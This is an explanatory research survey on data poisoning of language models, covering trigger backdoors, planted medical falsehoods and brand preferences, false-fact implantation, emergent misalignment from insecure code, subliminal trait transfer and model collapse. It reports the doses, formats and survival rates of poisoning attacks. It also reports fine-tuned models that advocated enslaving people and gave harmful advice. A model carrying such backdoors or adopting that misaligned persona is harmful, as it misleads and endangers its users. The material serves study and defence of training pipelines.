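This test favors the defender, though, because the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German and trained the models not to produce it. Developers who don't know that a backdoor exists can't choose their examples so well. Souly and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and earlier results are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor survived and the one aimed at harmful requests didn't, perhaps because ordinary safety training includes many harmful requests but nothing that resembles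 a trigger followed by random characters.

### Medical falsehoods

Wrong medical advice from a chatbot is harder to spot in fluent prose than sudden gibberish is. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, by replacing some of its text with AI-written articles containing medical misinformation. Models trained with only 0.001 per cent of the tokens replaced were more likely to repeat medical errors than models trained on the unaltered data.

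The researchers trained their own models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, according to the study's supplement. (A summary for doctors by NYU Langone, the hospital system where the lead researcher works, wrongly implies that they poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.) The larger models' training data contained 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001 per cent is about a million tokens, or some 1,700 of the fake articles, averaging 600 tokens each.

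To measure harm, the researchers had the models complete short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. They counted a passage as harmful if it contained advice that could hurt a patient who followed it. These were small research models that no clinic used, and the study doesn't show how often a doctor or patient would believe such a passage.

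The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests. Two of these, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, measure general language ability, for instance by having the model predict the last word of a story. The others draw on medical exams and research abstracts. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

There are probably two reasons why the tests missed the poison. A model that has learned falsehoods about vaccines will get vaccine questions wrong, but an exam covering all of medicine has few of them, so the model's average score barely changes. Small models are also likely to do poorly on licensing questions even without poison, so their scores have little room to fall. A normal benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has learned a particular falsehood, and finding it requires asking about that subject. Alber and colleagues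 also developed a way to screen a model's answers against a database of medical relationships.

In their supplement, the researchers classified the sources in The Pile by how easily outsiders could insert misinformation. Most mentions of medical concepts came from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts, which they considered safe because of peer review, but a significant number came from Common Crawl. They also considered Wikipedia safe because its editors remove vandalism, though they accepted that a well-timed false edit could get into the training data.

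### Preferences that fade and facts that need repetition

Graf and colleagues tested milder untriggered claims: that Citroën is better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, or Pfizer better than Moderna. They trained models of five sizes on data that included small amounts of such text, then gave them post-training that contained no poison. The table shows the results when poison made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining tokens. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a poisoned model and a clean model of the same size preferred the promoted company.

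| Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining had a similar effect on models of every size, but post-training removed much more of it in the larger ones. The effect left in the 1.3-billion-parameter model may be partly noise. It hardly depended on the dose, since it was 2.3 points with a hundredth as much poison, and the researchers tested only 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies.

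The format of the poison mattered too. The figures in the table are for text that looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking the two speakers, the effect after pretraining was nearly as large, but after post-training the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no effect. In the rewriting test, the claims survived in about two-thirds of documents but the question-and-answer format in only about one-third, so rewriting tends to leave an attacker's claims in a form that has less lasting influence.

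Post-training may not protect large models. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different comparisons and different post-training data, and it isn't clear which difference explains their conflicting results.

Teaching a false fact to a model that has already finished pretraining seems to take a lot of text. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically adopted their false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 artificial documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and that less plausible claims needed more. For the more plausible claims, repeating 2,000 documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones with the same total amount of training. For one of the least plausible, the model's agreement in open-ended questions was 80 per cent with the different documents and 50 per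 cent with the repeated ones.

Beyond a certain point, more documents may add little. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8 per cent of them with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 documents, and 32 per cent with 500. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studied repeated falsehoods in continued pretraining, heavier doses also damaged the model's writing. The model could still produce the false fact, but its explanations became repetitive and lost their logical structure, which would make the poisoning easier to notice.

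### Why the doses can't be compared directly

Converted into tokens, the doses in these experiments look surprisingly similar:

| What the planted text taught | Dose with a measurable effect | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 420,000 |
| Gibberish after a trigger, tested after post-training | 0.001% of tokens | 1 million |
| Medical misinformation | 0.001% of tokens | 1 million (for 104.7 billion in all) |
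| A preference for one company, tested before post-training | 0.001% of tokens | 26,000 to 520,000 |
| A false fact, added after pretraining | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | 1 to 5 million |

The experiments measured very different kinds of success. In one, the model produced gibberish on nearly every triggered prompt, whereas in another it preferred Citroën to Renault only a few per cent more often than before. The experiments also added their text at different stages of training. Their results therefore don't support a general rule that about a million tokens will teach a model anything.

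Graf and colleagues combine their 0.13 per cent with the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues to estimate the effort a real attack would take. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. This estimate treats a comment as equivalent to a document, but the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the comments 37.5 words, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction of the poisoned text. The documents were also mostly gibberish, which the rewriting test almost completely removed. The calculation gives a rough idea of scale, but no one has shown that 250 short comments can implant a backdoor.

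A more basic difference is that a trigger phrase occurs nowhere in clean text, whereas a false fact usually competes with true statements about the same thing. Suppose a model simply matches the frequencies in its training data, and the data contains *m* false statements about a fact and *n* true ones. It will then give the false version a probability of

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{m}{m + n}$$

For a trigger, *n* is zero. The poisoned documents are the only evidence about what follows the phrase, and adding more clean text doesn't change that. If the clean text instead states a fact correctly 1,000 times and an attacker adds 250 false statements, the false version gets a probability of 20 per cent. If the training set grows twentyfold and the true statements grow with it, that probability drops to about 1.2 per cent. To keep it at 20 per cent, the attacker would need 5,000 false statements.

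Real models don't follow this formula exactly. Under it, even a single poisoned document would fully control how a model responds to a trigger, yet 100 documents weren't enough in the experiment. The formula also leaves out how plausible a claim is and what kind of page it appears on. But it shows why a fixed number of documents could be enough to plant a backdoor but not to override a well-known fact.

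A direct test would keep the number of false statements constant and vary the number of true ones, but none of these experiments did that. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text, but the behaviours they studied depended on triggers. Alber and colleagues chose medical terms ranging from very common ones, such as those for depression and stroke, to rare drug names, so comparing the doses required for each term would be a good start. Krestnikov's small models tended to favour whichever of two consistent rules was more frequent in their training data, which supports the formula, but he did not vary the proportions separately from the amounts.

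The results from Graf and colleagues indirectly test whether the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, because their larger models also had larger training sets. About 260,000 tokens of poison, or 0.01 per cent of the training data, raised the planted preference by 9.5 points after pretraining in the 65-million-parameter model. In the 709-million-parameter model, about 284,000 tokens, or 0.001 per cent, raised it by 11.1 points. A similar amount of poison had a similar effect even though the larger model had learned from 11 times as much clean text. For these claims, the amount seems to have mattered more than the share, as it did for the backdoors.

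However, the clean models had almost no preference between the companies, choosing the promoted one 52 to 55 per cent of the time. This suggests that ordinary text contained little to contradict the poisoned documents. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which could hide some of the effect of dilution. Less plausible falsehoods needed more documents, which suggests that competing text does matter when a model has already learned something different. A fixed number of poisoned documents is therefore most likely to work for claims that hardly anyone else has written about, such as the reputation of a small company, and least likely to work for widely documented facts, such as the boiling point of water.

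### Cases outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know why a model repeats a falsehood because they put it in the training data themselves. Tian and Rizoiu, for instance, used real bushfire posts, but they trained the models on those posts themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that any commercial chatbot learned from them.

In 2026, some opponents of AI have publicly called for people to poison training data. The finding about 250 documents doesn't transfer well to a loose campaign, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. If a thousand participants each publish different mistakes, they add random errors, which Krestnikov's experiments suggest do less damage than consistent ones. Developers can also learn from an open campaign what to look for, and they can exclude the websites that take part.

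Counting those websites, or the pages they have served to crawlers, doesn't show that a model has changed. It would be better evidence if a model with search switched off repeated a falsehood unique to the campaign, and an otherwise similar model trained before the campaign did not. A false answer that appears only when search is on comes from live search, not from training, even if the campaign wrote the page it found.

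It takes far less false text to mislead an AI system through live search than through training. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that look up sources and write reports. None of them reached the false conclusions being tested when there were no misleading documents, but a single misleading document led them to do so in 54.7 per cent of cases on average. Adding as many as four more made little difference.

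It would be especially hard to tell how a chatbot learned about an invented disease. Suppose someone makes up a name for an eye condition, posts two fake research papers about it, and finds a few weeks later that a chatbot describes it as real. A few documents might be enough to teach a model the name because, as with a trigger, there are no true statements about it to compete with them. But a chatbot that can search the web could just as easily have found the papers that way. If its training data ended before the papers appeared, it could only have got their content through search.

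A third possibility is that the chatbot made up the description from the name alone, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. To check, one could turn search off and ask about several other invented diseases that nobody has written about. If the chatbot describes those just as confidently, its answer about the first disease isn't evidence that it learned from the fake papers.

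## How does a planted falsehood reach answers, reasoning and decisions?

Once training ends, a false document can affect a model's answers only through the parameters it has changed. The simplest way to look for a change is to ask the model about the falsehood directly, such as by asking about an invented eye disease. But people also use language models to write briefings, plan recipes and choose between options, and the answer to a direct question may not reliably show how the falsehood affects those tasks.

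### From a false sentence to a changed answer

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.9 and "Berlin" at 0.01, and then trains on the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin." Before it computes probabilities, the model gives every token a score. The training step pushes the score of token *k* by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbf{1}[k = \text{Berlin}] - p_k$$

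where the first term is 1 for "Berlin" and 0 for every other token, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the token's current probability. "Berlin" gets a push of 0.99 upwards and "Paris" a push of 0.9 downwards. As "Berlin" becomes more probable, the pushes get smaller.

The algorithm changes the scores by adjusting the weights that turn "capital" and "France" into a prediction. The model uses many of the same weights for other sentences, so a repeated falsehood can also change answers to questions worded quite differently.

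In *Layer of Truth*, Svetlana Churina and colleagues looked for the point inside the network where such a change appears. They took 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible false alternative, such as the tiger. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text made up only of these statements, written in styles such as news stories and forum posts. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27–33 per cent when half were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The proportion of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the false one.

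A technique called the logit lens shows which answer the model would favour if its computation stopped at a given layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the switch to the false answer appeared mainly in the last dozen, though not for every fact. On a question about zebras and okapis, it had happened by layer 9. Copying activations from a clean model into a poisoned one restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, and worked best in the late layers.

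The late layers are closest to the output, so copying clean activations into them also copies much of the clean model's answer. The copying therefore doesn't show that the true fact survives deeper in the network and that only the late layers are corrupted. Churina and colleagues claim only that the late layers are involved.

The false answers also affected the models' explanations. Early in training, a model asked to justify a wrong atomic number for helium coherently explained that helium has four protons (it has two). When the researchers asked their questions in Russian, the models again answered fewer correctly, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one, so the falsehood had carried over only partly to a language in which they hadn't encountered it.

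### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu designed a game to test whether a model that gives a false answer also makes decisions based on it. Each model that had learned false capitals had a matching copy trained on the true ones, and neither model's training text mentioned the game.

Each round uses a board of eight cities, which includes the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program has to pick a country's capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The model never sees the whole board. For every city, the program knows what the seven answers should be if that city is the capital, and any two cities differ on exactly four questions. Three of the eight rows might look like this:

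| City | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The program picks the city whose row is closest to the model's answers. If the model answers as though the capital were Paris but gets one question wrong, the program still picks Paris. Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 separate Paris from Berlin, and Berlin can beat Paris only if at least three of those four answers match Berlin, or if two do and the tie-break goes to Berlin. If the model answers questions 1 and 2 as for Paris but 5 and 6 as for Berlin, its answers differ from each of the three rows in two places, so the cities tie. A model that has partly learned a falsehood can therefore make the program pick a city that nobody planted.

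The copy trained on true statements is necessary because further training can damage a model even when everything in it is true. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 77.4 to 73.3 per cent after training on text with the true capital, and to 73.0 per cent after training on text with a false one, so the falsehood explains little of the drop. In another test, a Llama model trained only on true statements answered every direct question about capitals correctly but repeated the same passage in response to all 768 decision questions.

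The table gives results for four of the eight models, in per cent, after 1,000 added statements per country.

| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | False capital picked in the game, after true / false training | True capital picked in the game, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
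| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |

In all eight models, false training raised the rate of picking the false capital by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, although the models preferred it on 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct questions. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, more than the false picks can explain, probably in part because mixed answers led the program to a third city.

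The models had learned a sentence, and what they learned carried over poorly to a different kind of question. The smallest Qwen model preferred the false capital 100 per cent of the time when choosing between two cities, and 94.5 per cent when choosing among eight. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the true capital from the false one, it favoured the false side only 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models trained on true statements. Most of the difference therefore appears when the model has to judge a list of cities, before the program corrects any errors. This makes it less likely that false picks rose only slightly because the models still had the right answer somewhere and used it when it mattered. For the two smallest models, the false documents also made up about 35 per cent of the training tokens, far more than an attacker could hope for on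 the web.

### Facts that pass the test

A model can answer a direct question correctly and still choose the falsehood in a decision. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a lower dose of 500 false statements per country, alongside 465 true ones. On direct questions, the smallest model preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. That is 41% of the changed picks, close to the 45% of all cases that the 15 represent, so preferring the true capital on direct questions gave almost no protection.

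The probabilities explain why. For the facts that passed, the model trained on true statements gave the true capital about 100 million times the probability of the false one (per token, on average). After false training, the true capital was only about 1.16 times as probable. For the facts that failed, the false capital was about 1.35 times as probable as the true one. In both groups, the probabilities had shifted greatly and ended up nearly even, but a pass-or-fail test records only which capital is more probable.

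This may also explain why answers in *Layer of Truth* stayed the same for long stretches of training and then flipped suddenly. Churina and colleagues take the flips as a sign that belief change isn't gradual. But they counted how many answers favoured the falsehood, and that count can jump even if the underlying probabilities shift steadily.

A model may also write a false answer even when it scores the true one higher. With three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found cases where a model wrote the false capital although the true one scored higher in a direct comparison, but no cases of the reverse.

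People often ask models to reason step by step because it improves the answers, but it can also lead a model to use a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When they asked for the answer alone, a model gave the Chilean peso for Chile. When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote the false capital "Berlin" and then "Euro". Over 231 such questions, the models gave an answer that fitted the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the answer. Few of these cases met the researchers' own conditions for a fair test, so they show that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

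### The arson story without its number

Real misinformation usually contains more than one wrong word. The Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires gave an inflated number and also described various kinds of legal action as arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of a model on these posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. (The paper calls the model Qwen3.5 in one place and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters in another.) The posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each copy 12 requests, such as to write a short news brief about the fires, which produced 36 answers per condition.

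In 15 of the 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 answers, and models trained on neutral text in 1. Thirteen of the 15 answered requests that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

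To find out which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When a passage said "arrests for arson", the claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 58.3 per cent of answers if the number was the correct 24, and in 66.7 per cent if it was 183. When the passage described people as charged over alleged deliberately lit fires, the claim appeared in no answers, even with the wrong number. Each figure comes from only 12 answers, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all three copies. Correcting the number in the posts but not the wording would therefore have done little to stop the claim about arson arrests.

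The wrong number still had effects even as the models repeated it less often. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had faced charges over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. As training went on, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but wrong outcomes on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still above both thresholds, while the correct number, 24, is below both. Models trained on neutral text also reached 68 wrong outcomes, and no model gave the correct number at the end, so misinformation explains only part of the errors.

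### What training on the truth restored

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to correct the models in the capitals experiment. Further training on text that left out the affected countries didn't remove the false answers, and in one study it made them more common. Training on true statements about those countries removed the false answers. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of comparisons.

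But in the game, the same corrected models picked the true capital only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 12.5 per cent expected from random picks. Models that had never learned the falsehoods and then received the same correction scored 88.4 per cent. The models that had learned the falsehoods now gave yes-or-no answers that were close to random. Few of their errors were a return to the false capitals, which came up on only 25 of 825 boards.

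Before the correction, the poisoned models had scored between 81 and 94 per cent in the game. Training on the truth therefore caused the visible damage, but only in models previously trained on falsehoods. In these models, the false statements had entirely replaced the true ones. When models had learned both together, correction restored the direct answers, and game accuracy was still 82.7 per cent, compared with 88.8 before. Nobody has explained the difference, and all these results come from one small model, but they do show that a corrected answer isn't enough to establish that a model is working properly again.

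### Facts with a world around them

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that a planted falsehood can affect responses to requests that don't mention it. Their models used the false baking temperature of 450 °F when writing software for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. The falsehood also affected their answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries and their rough estimates of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, since a hotter oven would wear out sooner. The researchers planted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, and had another model judge whether each response fitted the false version or the true one better.

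The difference from the capitals game probably comes mostly from the training text. Tian and Rizoiu repeated a bare statement in five sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues first described a world in which the falsehood was true, with reasons and consequences, and then generated textbooks, news articles and academic papers set in that world. When they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. The models also differed greatly in size, and Slocum and colleagues' main experiments used 70 billion parameters. Neither team played the capitals game with a model trained on varied documents, which would be a useful test.

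It made no clear difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models can learn to favour a reliable source, but their sources had a track record within the training data, whereas a famous name added to a false document only makes it look credible.

The planted claims also held up well when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this reduced false answers only slightly. When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the poisoned models usually kept to it and often cited supporting details from the false documents. Claims supplied only in a prompt held up much less well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that even a model trained to accept whatever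 facts its prompt supplied gave them up when challenged.

More reasoning didn't help either. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, for up to 30 steps of critical thought, or up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F but still ended with 450 °F. This makes sense if the model can compare the claim only with other things it learned in training, because reasoning can expose a contradiction between two claims but can't test either one in a real oven.

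Falsehoods took hold least well when they contradicted a great deal of other knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The researchers could predict much of the outcome from the probability the original model had assigned to each false claim. A false report of a golfer's career decision, which contradicts very little, took hold easily. So did false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, which nothing contradicted. Internal evidence from the truth probes showed much the same pattern as the models' behaviour.

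### Insecure code and bad advice

In all these cases, the effects stayed on or close to the subject of the false text. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they spread further. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions, it gave harmful advice, proposed that AI systems should enslave people, or produced something similar. The original GPT-4o never did so, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model's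 behaviour goes against what its developers and users want.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the alarming answers, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention that the training examples seem to express. Insecure code written for a lesson fits a helpful teacher, but code with a hidden flaw fits an assistant that harms its users. A model can reproduce code of the second kind by becoming more like that assistant in general.

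Unlike insecure code, wrong advice is a false statement. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong answers in every subject led to broad misalignment, and to more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Betley and colleagues report that the study also found features inside the model that training on insecure code had strengthened, including one it calls a "toxic persona". These features also became active on unrelated questions, which supports the idea that the model had learned to write as a certain kind of character.

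Later work has repeated the basic result, though unevenly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and found that its deception score rose by 23.1 percentage points and its errors on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 19.5 points. A model can therefore become less truthful about the world after training on only computer code. The same paper cites a study that found no effect of insecure code on Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared insecure with secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models, and found that alignment fell in all four after the insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a lot between questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear.

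These experiments don't imply that a few pages of bad medical advice on the web could make a model harmful to its users. In one test that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code, and a little further training on harmless examples reduced it. Most of the studies used wrong answers written by other models. In the one test that used wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared alongside incoherent writing, which makes the result harder to interpret.

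### Owls in lists of numbers

A careful enough reader could find something wrong with the insecure code or the wrong advice, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a trait passing between models through data with nothing wrong to find. The researchers instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

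Misalignment also passed from teacher models to students through lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers. They also gave about 2 per cent more false answers on TruthfulQA. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded the 56 per cent of solutions that had a wrong answer or showed signs of misalignment, but students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

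The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which is the best evidence that the filters didn't simply miss some hint. A hint about owls should influence any model, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B didn't reliably pass their preferences to each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, and they reportedly started from the same parameters. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, also had no effect.

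Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which goes roughly as follows. Teacher and student start with the same parameters. The teacher's training moves its parameters by a small step Δ<sub>T</sub>, which reduces some loss, such as a penalty for not mentioning owls. For any input at all, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student learns to copy the teacher's output (here by reducing the squared difference), its own step Δ<sub>S</sub> is proportional to *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. The two steps then satisfy

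$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \;\propto\; \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. Except in special cases, it moves at least slightly towards the teacher and becomes more inclined to mention owls too. The argument holds whatever the input was about, but it covers only a single small step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be after ordinary training.

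Researchers still dispute how far the effect extends. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for some animals didn't transfer in some models, for unknown reasons. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results with GPT models hard to analyse. If the paper is right, the effect may not arise when developers train all of a language model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, so a shared starting point can matter outside language models, but this doesn't settle whether the effect in large language models depends on LoRA.

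Developers usually judge training data by reading it or having software read it. These experiments show how this can fail even when the reader makes no mistakes. The bushfire passages with the right number still taught a false story. The same insecure code had different effects depending on the request that came before it. Correct mathematics solutions made one model misaligned because of the model that wrote them. To judge model-generated text, a developer would also need to know what the model that wrote it had learned and whether that model shares a starting point with the one being trained.

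## What happens when models learn from the errors of earlier models?

Developers who collect text from the web usually don't know whether a model wrote a page, or which model did. A company puts chatbot-written product descriptions on its website, a student posts an essay that a model drafted, and a crawler saves both. The next model then trains on any mistakes in that text, even though nobody planted them.

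### How much of the web comes from models

The best estimate is that about a third of newly published web pages in English are AI-generated or AI-assisted. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded those under 100 words, and ran the rest through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. By mid-2025, it classed about 35 per cent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

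In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of the pages, but in 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew acknowledges that these aren't a random selection. The 35 per cent figure also covers more than three years of writing, so the share among pages published in 2026 is probably higher.

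Training sets contain old pages too, so the share of all pages also matters. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In a simplified form, the correction is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

where *f* is the proportion of human-written pages that a detector wrongly flags, and *s* is the proportion of AI-written pages it catches. They estimated *f* from snapshots made before 2022, when hardly anyone published text by language models, and *s* from collections of texts whose origin was known. They concluded that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The figure was 32.8 per cent for pages only in English, and it ranged from 5.8 per cent on .gov domains to 29.5 per cent on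 .com.

Visokay and colleagues' figure for English is about three times Pew's, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same main detector. AI-written pages that the detector missed explain only a little of the gap. If it caught 72 per cent of AI-written pages, as it did on one benchmark, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, Pew's estimate would rise from 10 per cent to about 13. The teams also used different thresholds, and Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The upward trend is much better established than any single percentage.

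More AI text doesn't necessarily mean more false text. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI writing and the rate of false statements, though with only 33 months of data they could have missed a modest effect. They did find that AI-written pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were.

### Rare cases disappear first

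A loss of variety is also the main prediction of research on model collapse, the gradual degradation of models that learn from earlier models' outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this collapse with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on new articles from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process.

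Later models still learned some of the task but did worse than the first. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Without the original articles, the models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about English church towers, the second model wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the shift towards probable text may come from that choice.

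Rare cases are vulnerable even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements about boiling water, and only one mentions the lower boiling point on a certain mountain. A model that matches these frequencies gives that statement a probability of 0.1 per cent. If it then writes 1,000 statements for the next model, the chance that none of them mentions the mountain is

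$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If a model's output happens to leave out a rare statement, the next model trained on that output has no example to copy. A statement that makes up 30 per cent of the corpus has practically no chance of being lost this way in one generation. But if each model keeps learning from the last one's output, chance eventually eliminates every statement except one. Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of a statement being the one that survives equals its original share. If 95 per cent of a corpus gives the boiling point of water as 100 °C and 5 per cent as 90 °C, there is a 5 per cent chance that only the wrong figure remains.

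The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose people's heights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and each model estimates its average and variance from *M* heights generated by the previous model. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own average. This comes out slightly too small, because a sample's average lies closer to its own members than the true average does. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*M* each time, so after *n* generations

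$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^n$$

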